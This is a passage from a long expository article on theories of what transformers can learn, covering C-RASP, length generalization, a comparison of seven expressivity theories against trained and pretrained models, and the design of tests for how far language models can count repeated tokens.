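Huang and colleagues proved that if a task has a C-RASP program, an idealized learner will generalize to longer inputs. For each maximum length n, this learner considers the transformers that are correct on every input up to length n/2 and picks one that is nearly the simplest, according to a score that penalizes layers, heads, large or very precise weights, and attention that depends on long distances. Once n is large enough, the chosen transformer is also correct on every input up to length n.

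The proof works because the limit on complexity leaves only finitely many algorithms. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake on some input, and the learner rejects it once training reaches that input's length.

The theorem doesn't show that tasks without a program will fail at twice the training length. For copying and addition, a weaker result shows that the idealized learner keeps failing if test lengths grow fast enough relative to training lengths. The remaining evidence for predicting failure is experimental. Real training also differs from idealized training because it uses only a sample of the possible inputs and doesn't search for the simplest solution. The theorem covers models with learned position vectors or no position encoding, but not RoPE.

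It also doesn't give how long the training texts must be for the model to generalize. For programs with one layer of counting and constants no larger than T, *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) proved that training on texts up to a length proportional to T² is enough. For programs with two or more layers, *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proved that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient training length from the size of the program.

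The proof converts any polynomial equation into a two-layer program that accepts at least one text if the equation has a solution in whole numbers, and accepts none otherwise. To tell this program apart from one that rejects everything, the learner needs a text long enough to encode a solution. No general method can tell whether such an equation has a solution, so none can calculate how long that text might have to be. If the model's numbers have a fixed precision, a bound does exist, but it grows exponentially with the size of the program. A forecaster can therefore use C-RASP to identify a kind of task that should fail on long inputs, but has to measure the length at which failure begins.

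### Tests on small models

Huang and colleagues trained small transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. In eight algorithmic tasks, including majority, parity, addition and copying, the models generalized to longer inputs when a program for the task existed and failed when none existed or the researchers had found none. The theory also predicted an effect of position encoding. Copying text without repeated tokens requires looking one token back, and models generalized on this task only with position vectors.

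They also tested 17 regular languages (tasks with a fixed number of states to track). They found programs for 13 and proved that the other four have none. The models generalized to longer inputs on all 13 and failed on the other four. One of those four tasks was deciding whether the last symbol other than 2 in a string is a 0, which requires tracking only two states.

These results are only partly predictions, because researchers had already tested transformers on the same 17 languages and on most of the algorithmic tasks. Yang, Veseli and colleagues ran a better test in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (August 2026). They devised an algorithm that decides whether any regular language has a C-RASP program, so the prediction no longer depends on someone finding a clever proof. They applied it to 125 languages, many of them randomly generated, then trained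 models on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect well beyond the training length for languages with a program and fell quickly for the others.

Two of the languages look almost identical. One consists of strings built from the blocks "ab" and "bbaa", and the other uses "ab" and "aabb". We can see the difference by treating each a as a step up and each b as a step down, so that every block ends at the height where it started.

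In the language with "aabb", a model at height 1 must track whether it has already reached height 2, because the next step must be down only if it has. A program can keep a tally of steps at each height, but the tally must return to zero after every block or it will drift. Since "aabb" is "ab" with an extra up and down in the middle, that extra pair must add zero, so the tally is the same before and after the visit to height 2. In "bbaa", a tally can distinguish the way down from the way back by adding one for the second step down and subtracting one for the last step up. Only the language with "bbaa" has a program, and the models' results on the two languages differed sharply.

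These models had no position encoding, and separator tokens kept them from reading the latest symbol directly. With position information, a C-RASP program could check whether the previous symbol was an "a" or a "b", which is enough to solve the "aabb" language as well. A forecast based on C-RASP therefore has to use the version of C-RASP that matches the model's position encoding.

Yang and colleagues also chose the model size that did best on the longest strings, then plotted the best of up to five successful training runs. Their successes show what training can achieve, which may be better than what a typical run achieves. This selection makes the failures more convincing, because even the best run failed.

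Both kinds of prediction are open to doubt. With a fixed number of bits, the weight of a single token in a plain average eventually rounds to zero as the input gets longer. Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, account for this and conclude that transformers can't recognize correctly nested brackets even when the depth is limited. But C-RASP has a short program for that task, and Huang and colleagues' models generalized on brackets nested up to 12 deep.

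C-RASP can also wrongly predict failure, because it has no operation for matching a query to a key. To find the word after "door", a program needs a separate line for every possible pair of tokens, which would be about 69 billion lines for Gemma's 262,144 tokens. C-RASP predicts failure on a harder task with several lookups in a row, but small transformers trained on that task in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) generalized to longer inputs.

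### Predictions for pretrained models

Small models trained on a single task differ greatly from chatbots. *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the same predictions hold for Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, at sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters. In the retrieval tasks, the model was given a string of letters and digits and had to produce the token to the left or right of a given symbol. In the copying tasks, it had to reproduce a string forwards or backwards. According to C-RASP, direction shouldn't matter in any of these tasks, but repeated tokens should make copying harder.

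They then fine-tuned GPT-2, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, on strings of up to 100 tokens and tested it on 101 to 200. The table compares the predictions with both sets of results:

| Task | Has a program? | Llama and Qwen, up to 50 tokens | Fine-tuned GPT-2, 101–200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the neighbour of a symbol that occurs once | Yes | Good to the right, worse to the left | Perfect |
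| Find the neighbour of a symbol's first occurrence | Yes | Poor | Perfect |
| Find the neighbour of a symbol's last occurrence | No | Poor | Accuracy drops |
| Copy a string without repeats | Yes | Good forwards, worse backwards | Perfect |
| Copy a string with repeats | No | Nearly perfect forwards, worse backwards | Accuracy drops |

Applying C-RASP directly to Llama would have led to wrong predictions for several of these results. Every model was better at retrieval to the right than to the left, for every prompt and length, and copying repeated tokens forwards was nearly perfect. However, C-RASP concerns inputs longer than those in training, and 50 tokens is much shorter than the texts of many thousands of tokens that these models trained on.

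Longer texts produced the predicted kind of error. Veitsman and colleagues asked the models to copy paragraphs of about 500 tokens of randomized lorem ipsum, a Latin-like filler text. They called a token ambiguous if different tokens followed it in different places in the paragraph, so that knowing the current token isn't enough to determine the next one. Almost every copying error began at an ambiguous token. This pattern is less striking because lorem ipsum uses a small set of words, so many of its tokens are probably ambiguous. The same models copied passages from recent research papers perfectly, so meaningful text evidently helps.

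The difference between retrieving to the left and to the right comes from the training data. A circuit called an induction head retrieves the token to the right of an earlier occurrence of the current token. An earlier attention head records at each position which token came before it. The induction head finds positions where that record matches the current token and copies the token there. If "open" followed "door" earlier in the text, the circuit predicts "open" when "door" appears again. An anti-induction head instead finds the earlier "door" and copies the token recorded as coming before it.

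Training a model to predict the next token gives it constant practice at copying forward and much less at copying backward. When Veitsman and colleagues disabled the induction heads, forward copying collapsed and backward copying barely changed. Disabling the anti-induction heads had the opposite effect. Fine-tuning on backward copying strengthened the anti-induction heads, and the gap between the two directions largely disappeared.

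Fine-tuning did not remove the failures on last occurrences and repeated tokens. After fine-tuning, the results on all ten tasks, counting each direction separately, matched C-RASP's predictions. The architecture seems to determine which skills can extend to longer inputs after targeted training, and the pretraining data seems to determine which of those skills a model shows without that training. But the fine-tuning evidence comes from one fairly small model, and nobody has established what counts as a "longer" input for a model already trained on very long texts.

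The difference in direction also affects practical tasks. Given a list of commits (saved changes to a program) from newest to oldest, the Llama models were almost perfect at listing the ones to undo in that order, but less accurate at listing them in reverse. The Qwen models couldn't do the task in either order.

### Does written reasoning extend to longer problems?

Written reasoning can let a model solve a task that has no program for answering it directly. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for working out parity in writing that uses only counts and the previous token. The model alternates between E for even and O for odd, starting with E, until it has written one more letter than the input has 1s. For 1101, which has three 1s, it writes E, O, E, O, and the last letter is the answer.

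Kraus and colleagues proved that if C-RASP can produce every step of a task's written reasoning with a fixed vocabulary, the task is in TC0. For a task outside TC0, the idealized learner will fail on sufficiently long reasoning, whatever format the steps use. Tracking five shuffled cups is probably such a task. The earlier polynomial-time result for written steps concerns what a model can express, so it doesn't mean that a model trained on short problems will learn to solve longer ones.

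The two tasks from earlier in this section are obstacles to imitating a computer. The model has to refer to arbitrary places in its memory, which runs into the problem of copying repeated tokens. It also has to find what it last wrote in each place, which means finding a last occurrence.

Kraus and colleagues get around the first obstacle by giving every place its own label, which they call a signpost. They get around the second by recording changes instead of values. Suppose a lamp starts off. The logs "on, on, off" and "off, on, on" contain the same counts but end in different states. If the log records only changes, the state is

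(number of changes from off to on) − (number of changes from on to off)

which is 1 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off. After "off to on, on to off, off to on", the result is 2 − 1 = 1, so the lamp is on. The model no longer has to find the last entry, because counting is enough.

With both changes, the idealized learner can learn to carry out any computation at any length, and the written reasoning grows only in proportion to the number of steps. The proof requires unlimited labels and uses an extension of C-RASP from *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026). A real model needs only enough labels for its longest input, and Kraus and colleagues put that number at half the input's length in tokens. Gemma 4 31B would need 131,072 labels, half the size of its vocabulary.

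The researchers tested the formats on models with 25 million parameters, training on problems up to length 30 and testing up to length 60. On parity, the model that recorded changes generalized to twice the training length, while one with a simpler format failed. On the five-cups task, models with labels alone performed well up to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding change records improved performance further. These results come from the best three training runs for each format, which they picked using a set of problems that included longer ones.

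The formats also helped larger models without any training. Kraus and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Small 24B and Qwen2.5 7B five worked examples with ordinary numbers as labels. The labels generally improved accuracy on logic formulas and the cups task, especially on longer problems.

In another test, the models read code that repeatedly changed the values of variables and had to give the final values immediately. All three did much better when each line had a comment such as "node_b: 1 -> 0". Part of this gain may come simply from repeating the new value. A comparison with comments that give only the new value would show how much.

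## How often the theories have been right

C-RASP is one of several theories about what transformers can do, and the theories often disagree. Parity, for example, has no C-RASP program but is in TC0. In October 2026, Altabaa and colleagues worked out what seven theories predict for the same 19 tasks, then tested the predictions on small transformers and pretrained language models.

### Seven pictures of a transformer

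Each theory replaces the transformer with a simpler version. A task counts as easy if that version can do it and hard if it can't.

| Theory | Simplified picture | Tasks predicted hard |
|---|---|---|
| Star-free languages | Each attention head picks exactly one earlier token, so the model can follow the order of events but can't count | 11 of 19 |
| AC0 | Heads still pick one token each, but in either direction; equivalent circuits have fixed depth and no majority gates | 6 of 19 |
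| TC0 | Fixed-depth circuits with majority gates, which can average over the whole text | 2 of 19 |
| C-RASP | Programs that move information only by counting earlier positions | 12 of 19 |
| MPC | Positions are separate computers that exchange short messages for a fixed number of rounds, with no limit on the work each one does | 2 of 19 |
| BAPO | Wherever you cut the text, only a short summary and a few chosen tokens can pass from the first part to the second | 6 of 19 |
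| Sensitivity | Training rarely finds functions whose answer depends on every input bit | 1 of 9 |

MPC stands for massively parallel computation and BAPO for bounded attention prefix oracle. Sensitivity, the only theory of learnability, covers just nine tasks because it applies only to yes-or-no questions about bit strings. Where nobody had worked out a theory's prediction for a task, Altabaa and colleagues proved it.

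In some of the tasks, the model has to compute a property of a whole string of bits, such as its parity, its majority value or whether every bit is 1. In others, it has to fetch the item at a given position, combine two or three items, add binary numbers or match brackets. In the graph tasks, it has to determine whether a network contains a certain connection or route. Altabaa and colleagues deliberately included tasks on which the theories disagree.

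### Average sensitivity

The sensitivity theory comes from Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* For a string x of n bits, let s(x) be the number of bits that would change the answer if you flipped them one at a time. The average sensitivity is the mean over all 2ⁿ strings:

AS(n) = (sum of s(x) over all strings of length n) / 2ⁿ

For parity, flipping any bit changes the answer, so s(x) and its average are both n. For the majority of three bits, the strings 000 and 111 have a sensitivity of 0, because no single flip changes which bit is more common. The other six strings have a sensitivity of 2. In 110, for instance, flipping either 1 changes the answer, but flipping the 0 doesn't. The average is 6 × 2 / 8 = 1.5, half the average for parity on three bits.

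The gap in average sensitivity between parity and majority widens with length because few long strings are close to a tie. Majority's average sensitivity is about √(2n/π) for n bits, which gives 8 at 101 bits and 80 at 10,001 bits, compared with 101 and 10,001 for parity. The theory predicts that parity is hard and majority isn't, because it classes a task as hard if its average sensitivity grows in proportion to the length of the input.

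### Three experiments

Altabaa and colleagues tested learning within the trained lengths on one small architecture with four layers and RoPE. They trained it separately at input lengths from 8 to 256 items, with up to 65,536 examples, and tested it on new inputs of the same length. They counted a task as easy if at least one training run passed at length 256.

They trained models on inputs of length 8 to 32 and tested them on lengths up to 256. They tried 27 configurations (three model sizes, each with nine ways of handling position) and trained each five times. A task counted as easy if at least one of the 135 models passed at every length. They excluded the three tasks that fetch items by position from this comparison because they had to limit the positions used in the questions, which changed the tasks.

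The pretrained models were GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all run without reasoning. Each prompt explained the task and gave three solved examples. A task counted as easy if any of the five models passed it on inputs of 128 items.

Most scores were corrected for guessing. If a is the accuracy and b is what the best constant answer would achieve, the score is

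(a − b) / (1 − b)

and a pass required 0.9. On a balanced yes-or-no task, that means 95% accuracy.

The table shows how often each theory matched the results:

| Forecaster | Trained lengths | Longer inputs | Pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | 16 of 19 | 13 of 16 | 12 of 17 |
| Star-free | 15 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 11 of 17 |
| AC0 | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| BAPO | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
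| TC0 | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| MPC | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| Sensitivity | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Always "hard" | 11 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 15 of 17 |

### The forecaster who always says "hard"

The last row, which I added to the paper's results, is a baseline that predicts "hard" for every task, so its score is the number of tasks that turned out to be hard. This baseline beats TC0 and MPC on trained lengths. Among the theories that cover every task, only C-RASP beats it on longer inputs. On pretrained models, the baseline beats all seven theories.

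Always predicting "hard" takes no skill and can't help anyone choose between two tasks, but it shows how much a score can depend on the mix of tasks. On both trained lengths and pretrained models, the six theories that cover everything rank in exactly the same order by score as by how often they predict "hard".

One way to remove this advantage is to shuffle a theory's predictions among the tasks. If a theory makes h "hard" and e "easy" predictions, and H tasks come out hard and E come out easy, the shuffled predictions will on average match

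(h H + e E) / (H + E)

of the results. For C-RASP on trained lengths, this gives (12 × 11 + 7 × 8) / 19 = 9.9 matches, and the real predictions got 16. On longer inputs, it's 8.3 against 13. On pretrained models, it's 11.2 against 12. C-RASP therefore shows considerable skill for small models trained on a single task, and almost none for pretrained ones. No other theory beats its own shuffled score on pretrained models by more than 1.5 tasks.

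The theories could still be useful for pretrained models despite this result, because the test was poorly suited to detecting predictive skill. Only two of the 17 tasks turned out to be easy, namely checking whether all or any of the bits are 1 and checking whether a connection is in a list. On short inputs, the pretrained models had some success with majority and with fetching items, so a test at 16 items might have split the tasks more evenly between easy and hard. The paper's table also counts closely related tasks separately, such as following two links and following three, so one wrong assumption can raise or lower a theory's score by several points.

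Altabaa and colleagues conclude that "hard" predictions are much more reliable than "easy" ones. Adding up all seven theories gives these figures:

| Prediction | Right on trained lengths | Right on longer inputs | Right on pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hard" | 34 of 40 | 27 of 34 | 38 of 40 |
| "Easy" | 47 of 83 | 33 of 68 | 11 of 69 |

Some of that difference also comes from the mix of tasks. For pretrained models, 95% of the "hard" predictions were right, but 88% of all tasks turned out to be hard. The advantage is more convincing on trained lengths, at 85% against 58%.

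It makes sense that "easy" predictions do worse. Some rest on weights that a theorist constructed by hand and that training may never produce. Others mean only that the theory didn't rule the task out.

### Instructive errors

Star-free, AC0 and BAPO all predicted that majority would be hard. In the first two, each attention head picks a single token, so it can't average over the whole input. In BAPO, the summary passed from one part of the text to the next is too small to hold a growing count. Attention in real transformers can average, and the small transformers learned majority and still solved it at eight times their longest training length. All five pretrained models nevertheless failed at 128 bits. Since the architecture can do the task, their failure probably has more to do with what they learned in training.

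C-RASP made the opposite mistake on one-hop induction, where the model has to find the most recent earlier occurrence of the last symbol and report the symbol that followed it. In "c a b c d a", the earlier "a" is followed by "b", so the answer is "b". C-RASP has no program for this because it can't match a query to a key. Small transformers learned it anyway, and 5 of the 27 configurations produced a model that worked at every length up to 256. They didn't have the same success with chains of two or three hops, which C-RASP correctly predicted would be hard.

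This result seems to conflict with the earlier finding that a fine-tuned GPT-2 got worse at finding last occurrences on longer inputs. Position encoding may explain the difference. GPT-2 uses a learned vector for each absolute position, while the small models succeeded with encodings based on relative distance.

Altabaa and colleagues also proved that retrieval requires large C-RASP programs. To look up one of 2^m stored items, a single softmax head needs vectors of only m + 2 entries, while a C-RASP program needs a number of counts that grows at least in proportion to 2^m / m. They also trained models whose heads could only take plain averages, as in C-RASP, and these models did substantially worse on many tasks.

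Checking whether a connection is in a list is a simple lookup, but the small transformers failed to learn it when training labelled only the final answer. C-RASP and star-free were counted as correct for predicting this failure. In a later version, the question came before the list and training labelled every connection as a match or not, and the same small design passed at length 256. If this version replaced the original, C-RASP's count of correct predictions at trained lengths would drop from 16 to 15, and TC0's would rise from 10 to 11. The pretrained models solved the original version without any special training, so C-RASP and star-free were wrong to predict that it would be hard for them.

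Every theory that covers bracket matching predicted that it would be easy when the nesting depth is limited. Small transformers learned it within the trained lengths but failed on longer strings. These tests used eight times the training length, whereas Huang and colleagues, who had reported success on a similar task, used three times. The grading was also strict, because a model given 256 pairs of brackets had to list the allowed next symbols correctly at all 513 positions. If errors were independent, passing would require 99.98% accuracy at each position.

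Matching a single type of bracket to any depth came out hard on trained lengths but easy on longer inputs because the experiments used different models. The design with RoPE passed only up to length 64. In the search over 27 configurations, one of the 135 models passed up to length 256. That model had no position encoding, only a marker at the start of the text.

None of the seven theories includes a tokenizer, and this omission matters for the pretrained models. Most prompts put a space between bits, but the addition problems used unbroken strings such as 11110110. A tokenizer that groups digits in threes from the left would split this into 111, 101 and 10. Small transformers with one token per bit also failed at long additions, so tokenization can't fully explain the failures.

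### Right about parity for the wrong reason

Star-free, AC0, C-RASP and sensitivity all correctly predicted that parity would be hard. The first three base this on limits to expressivity, but the models failed on eight-bit strings, which are too short for those limits to matter. There are only 256 such strings, and in the runs with 65,536 training examples, the models were trained on each one about 2,000 times. Their accuracy on the training examples was still between 49.7% and 59.1%, where guessing would give about 50%.

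*Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) constructs a four-layer transformer with ordinary softmax attention that computes parity at every input length. The model that couldn't learn parity on eight bits also had four layers. The paper also proves that one layer isn't enough, because the average sensitivity of a one-layer transformer grows only slightly faster than √n, where n is the input length.

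Hahn and Rofin propose a reason why training doesn't find such weights. When attention averages over n tokens, flipping one bit changes the average by only about 1/n. For parity, that small change has to reverse the answer, so some part of the model must magnify it. Layer normalization, which rescales each vector to a standard size, can do this if the vector's entries are almost equal beforehand, but it then also magnifies the effect of small changes in the weights.

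Their theorem makes this precise for models that answer +1 or −1 and have vectors that are wide compared with the number of layers. Change the weights slightly in a random direction. However small the change, on long enough inputs the average squared change in the output is at least about

AS(n) / n

where a complete reversal of an answer counts as 4. For parity this ratio is always 1. For majority it shrinks towards zero, so the theorem sets no meaningful limit. Weights that compute parity on long inputs therefore sit at a very sharp minimum, a point of low error surrounded by much higher error, and training is unlikely to find it or stay there.

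Altabaa and colleagues suspect that sensitivity comes closest to the cause of the failure. Their training results point to a problem with learning, but they are weaker evidence for this mechanism, because the theorem concerns long inputs and the models already failed at eight bits. Other researchers have trained transformers that learn parity on short lists, so the training recipe may be part of the cause.

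Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, looked at how much of the space of possible weights computes each function. They counted strings with a sensitivity of zero, meaning that no single flip changes the answer. Parity has none, while for majority most long strings are of this kind. They proved that a transformer with random weights almost surely has at least

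N^((D − 1) / (2L) − 5)

such strings once the length N is large enough, where D is the vector size and L the number of layers. Random weights therefore almost never compute parity on long inputs.

The same theorem also rules out reporting the first bit of a string, because flipping that bit always changes the answer. But Kövér and colleagues found that transformers learn this task reliably at moderate lengths. They explain that failures must appear eventually as strings get longer, but the theorem doesn't give the length at which they begin. For a model with 256-entry vectors and four layers, the formula gives N^26.9 strings, where N is the string length in bits. Only 2^N strings of that length exist, so the bound can't hold below about 207 bits.

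They also proved a broader result for more realistic models, in which layer normalization includes the small constant that software normally adds to avoid dividing by zero. Once the input is long enough, such a transformer can't answer any question that depends on the input with a fixed margin of confidence. This includes majority, so for long enough inputs the theory gives the same forecast as always predicting "hard". Kozachinskiy and colleagues' construction doesn't contradict this, because it has no layer normalization and counts any lead, however small, as an answer.

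Parity that depends on only two or three fixed positions has a low average sensitivity and is listed as easy in the table. But at each input length of 64 bits or more, at most one of 25 training runs succeeded. A forecast based on the "easy" label would be wrong about most of those runs.

### Position encoding and written reasoning

No position encoding worked best for every task. Sinusoidal encodings, which add fixed wave patterns to the embeddings, extended to longer inputs when the model had to fetch an item from one of the first 20 positions. Encodings based on relative distance worked for one-hop induction, and only models without a position encoding handled unlimited bracket depth. A task marked "easy" in the table can therefore still be hard for the configuration someone wants to deploy. Huang and colleagues' versions of C-RASP partly account for position, but none of the theories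 explains which encoding a model will learn to use well.

The predictions also apply only when the model answers immediately. Hahn and Rofin found that the sharp minimum for parity largely disappears when the model writes intermediate steps. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) identifies other tasks whose sensitivity grows in proportion to input length, including multiplication, finding a median and deciding whether a route connects two points in a network.

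With medium reasoning effort, GPT-5 solved most versions of the tasks up to 128 items. The exceptions were brackets, binary addition and checking whether the bits at three given positions are all 1. The bracket failures may be due to the answer format, which required 257 separate lists for a string of 128 pairs. Depending on the format, 3% to 25% of the responses ran out of tokens, but leaving those out wouldn't have changed any grade.

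### What the theories were built for

Theorists can fairly object that this comparison tests claims they never made. TC0 is an upper bound, so it can only rule tasks out. Its only "hard" predictions were for finding routes through directed and undirected networks, and both held in all three experiments. A C-RASP program, by contrast, guarantees only that suitable weights exist. Altabaa and colleagues applied each theory's dividing line between easy and hard tasks regardless of what its theorems establish, and none of their results refutes a theorem.

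The theorems also concern inputs of every length, which Kolaitis and Sengupta call a useful abstraction. They describe linking the theorems to trained models as a central challenge for the field. Most of the theories weren't designed to predict how a chatbot will do on an input of 128 items.

Theory can also help in designing models. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that combining attention with Gated DeltaNet layers lets a model express some problems that neither kind of layer can express alone. They then built a 7-billion-parameter model like Olmo 3, but with Gated DeltaNet layers in place of the windowed attention layers. It matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, after training on 49% fewer tokens. When both models used the YaRN method for long texts, it scored 76.9 on the RULER test at 64,000 tokens, compared with 70.9 for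 Olmo 3.

Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious why a model that can express a few more formal problems should do better on a test like MMLU, and offer a theoretical explanation. Even if they are right, we can't conclude from a more efficient model that the theory can predict particular failures. The new problems in their proof are related to running code, yet the hybrid scored lower than Olmo 3 on coding tests after the main stage of training, 17.1 against 19.6. After the next stage it was slightly ahead, 32.9 against 32.1.

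## Testing the forecasts on the trained model

The theories are a weak guide to pretrained models, so a forecaster has to check each prediction on the model itself before release. Counting repeated symbols is a good task to practise on because the inputs are easy to generate, each has one right answer, and people have blamed both the tokenizer and attention when models miscount.

### Writing the forecast down

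Suppose a quick trial shows that a new model can count copies of a one-token word, separated by commas, up to about 80 copies. A forecaster suspects that the real limit is on tokens. Each word and its comma take two tokens, so the limit would be 160 tokens. A list of three-token words uses four tokens per item and should reach that limit at 40 copies. The forecaster could record the test like this:

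| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Lists of 60 copies of one word, separated by commas |
| Matched pair | A word the tokenizer writes as one token, and a word with as many letters that it writes as three |
| Forecast | Errors on at most 5% of the one-token lists and at least 15% of the three-token lists |
| Lengths | Also every length from 30 to 90, to find where each kind of list fails |
| Settings | Reasoning off and on, each with and without a code tool; exact model version; output limit |
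| Comparison model | One whose tokenizer writes both words as single tokens |
| Dates | Written March 1, tested March 15 |

The 15% error threshold is low because, if the forecaster is right, 60 copies are far past the limit and most answers should be wrong. An error rate below 15% would therefore count heavily against the idea.

Three-token words also tend to be rarer than the words they are paired with, which could explain a difference in accuracy. If the comparison model also does worse on the rarer words, which it reads as single tokens, the number of tokens probably isn't the cause. Runs with reasoning or a code tool need separate forecasts, because the model may count by a different method.

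The number of trials depends on how small a difference matters. This table shows how often a simple rule would confuse an error rate of 5% with one of 15%:

| Trials | Call the rate high from | Wrong if the true rate is 5% | Wrong if the true rate is 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 errors | 26% | 18% |
| 50 | 5 errors | 10% | 11% |
| 100 | 10 errors | 3% | 6% |

A hundred trials are enough to check one kind of list against the forecast. Comparing two kinds takes more, because both rates are uncertain. Detecting a difference between rates of 5% and 15% with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 140 lists of each kind.

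The trials also have to differ from each other. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) ran each prompt with ten random seeds, but the models always picked the most likely token, so all ten answers were identical and amounted to one trial. In the example above, the forecaster would need 140 different words of each kind.

Venkatesh's experiment includes a matched pair of prompts, each with ten copies of "apple", separated by spaces in one and commas in the other. With spaces, Llama 3.2 3B answered 14 and Qwen2.5 1.5B answered 8. With commas, both answered 10. The ten words came to exactly ten tokens in all five models, so merged words can't explain the errors. With one prompt per condition, we can't tell how often commas would help.

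### Measuring counting capacity

Dai and Fan (2026) tested 205 models on this kind of counting in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*. They asked how many times "a" occurs in a sequence such as "a, a, a", lengthened the sequence one item at a time, and accepted only the exact number. A model's *counting capacity* is the length at which its answers are no longer mostly correct.

The first wrong answer is a poor measure of this. In 284 of 296 measurements, the model was right again at some greater length. Dai and Fan instead try every possible cut in the record. If there are a right and b wrong answers up to the cut, and c right and d wrong answers beyond it, the cut scores

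a ln(a/(a+b)) + b ln(b/(a+b)) + c ln(c/(c+d)) + d ln(d/(c+d))

where a term with a count of zero is zero. The capacity is the cut with the highest score, provided that accuracy is above one half before it and below one half after it. Suppose a model is right on lengths 1 to 4, wrong on 5, right on 6 to 8 and wrong on 9 to 12. A cut after 8 scores −3.0 and a cut after 4 scores −5.3, so the capacity is 8 and the error at 5 counts as a slip.

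The median capacity was 50 items, which the median model reached after using 0.045% of its context window. Claude Fable 5 reached 317, and Claude Opus 4 with reasoning on had the highest result, 627. Median capacity rose 1.6-fold between the models released in 2023 and those released in 2026, while the median context window grew about 80-fold, though only four of the models were released in 2023.

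Accuracy collapsed abruptly in all 294 records that Dai and Fan could fit. When they scanned ten models repeatedly, accuracy typically fell from 80% to 20% over a range of item counts equal to about a tenth of the model's capacity. GPT-5 fell from 80% at 98 items to 20% by 107. A tester who tried only 50, 100 and 200 items would miss most of this drop.

The symbol and the separator also affect the result, as these capacities for the letter "a" show:

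| Model | Commas | Spaces | Section signs (§) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning off | 370 | 141 | 42 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 351 | 217 | 349 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 189 | 125 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning off | 12 | 11 | 10 |

Dai and Fan ran 16 models on 11 encodings (combinations of symbol and separator) to compare how much the model and the encoding affect capacity. The choice of model accounted for 77% of the variance in the logarithm of capacity and the encoding for 6%. The rest came from noise and from encodings affecting some models more than others. These shares depend on which models are tested. Among six open models with similar capacities, the model accounted for 39% and the encoding for 30%.

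Reasoning barely helped models count. Dai and Fan tested 77 models with reasoning on and off, and the median change in counting capacity was zero, although the median model used 224 times as many output tokens with reasoning on. Their explanation is that the items are identical, so a model can write "37" but can't tell which "a" was the 37th when it looks back. Models get much further when each step has its own name. Claude Sonnet 5 has a counting capacity of 89, but it followed chains of about 300 links from one word to the next.

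A code tool can count the items exactly if it receives the original text, but it may get a corrupted copy if the model has to retype the sequence. Dai and Fan asked two models to copy the sequence into a tool call without counting it. Gemini 3.7 Flash copied reliably up to 420 items and Claude Sonnet 5 up to 448. On longer sequences, Gemini dropped blocks of 50 to 200 items, and Claude duplicated content.

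### What the architecture had predicted

Theory predicted that exact counting would eventually fail. In *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) studied how a one-layer model could count copies of a token. If the embedding has at least as many entries as the vocabulary has tokens, each token can have its own direction, and the model can keep a separate tally for each. Real models have far more tokens than embedding entries, about 49 times as many in Gemma 4 31B.

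The model can instead attend only to copies of the token in question. Each of n copies then gets a weight of 1/n, and the small network after the attention layer has to turn 1/n back into n. This gets harder as n grows because neighbouring values of 1/n move closer together. The difference between 1/50 and 1/51 is about 0.0004, while that between 1/317 and 1/318 is about 0.00001. Yehudai and colleagues proved that the network's width must grow in proportion to n.

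That result doesn't specify the length at which a given model will fail, and it covers only one method of counting. It also suggests that the count should become less precise gradually, with errors appearing first in the last digit. But 32 of Gemini 3.7 Flash's 47 wrong answers beyond its capacity were exactly 100 too low. When Dai and Fan asked for only the last digit, the model got it right 233 times out of 240, at lengths up to 479. Gemini reasons before it answers, however, so it may have dropped the hundred while writing its reasoning.

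Yehudai and colleagues found that pretrained models count well when the text contains only two symbols. Dai and Fan's sequences contain little besides an item and a separator, so a forecaster might even have expected good results on this test. The theory's predictions were more accurate for mixed sequences. When six open models had to count one item among distractors, accuracy fell to between 10% and 48%, at counts they could handle in uniform sequences.

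C-RASP doesn't give a length either. A C-RASP program can check whether there are exactly 50 a's, but it needs extra lines for each additional number it reports. Attention dispersion probably doesn't explain the failures on Venkatesh's short lists, because attention was spread about equally over the ten words in the models that failed and those that succeeded. Probes also recovered the correct count from inside the failing models, much as they had for letters.

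A model's size helps predict its capacity. Across 103 models with published parameter counts, Dai and Fan found a rank correlation of 0.69 between the two. But there are large exceptions. Gemma 4 26B reached 83 with reasoning off, and DeepSeek V3.2, with about 26 times as many parameters, reached 12. Training evidently matters too. DeepSeek V3-0324 and V3.1-Terminus have exactly the same number of parameters, which suggests the same architecture, but their capacities without reasoning were 30 and 13.

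The architecture gave a reason to expect failure at some length, but nobody had predicted what that length would be, how abrupt the failure would be, how the separator would affect it, or that reasoning would not help. Dai and Fan write that no result "predicts or forbids counting at any length".

### Why eleven items became twelve

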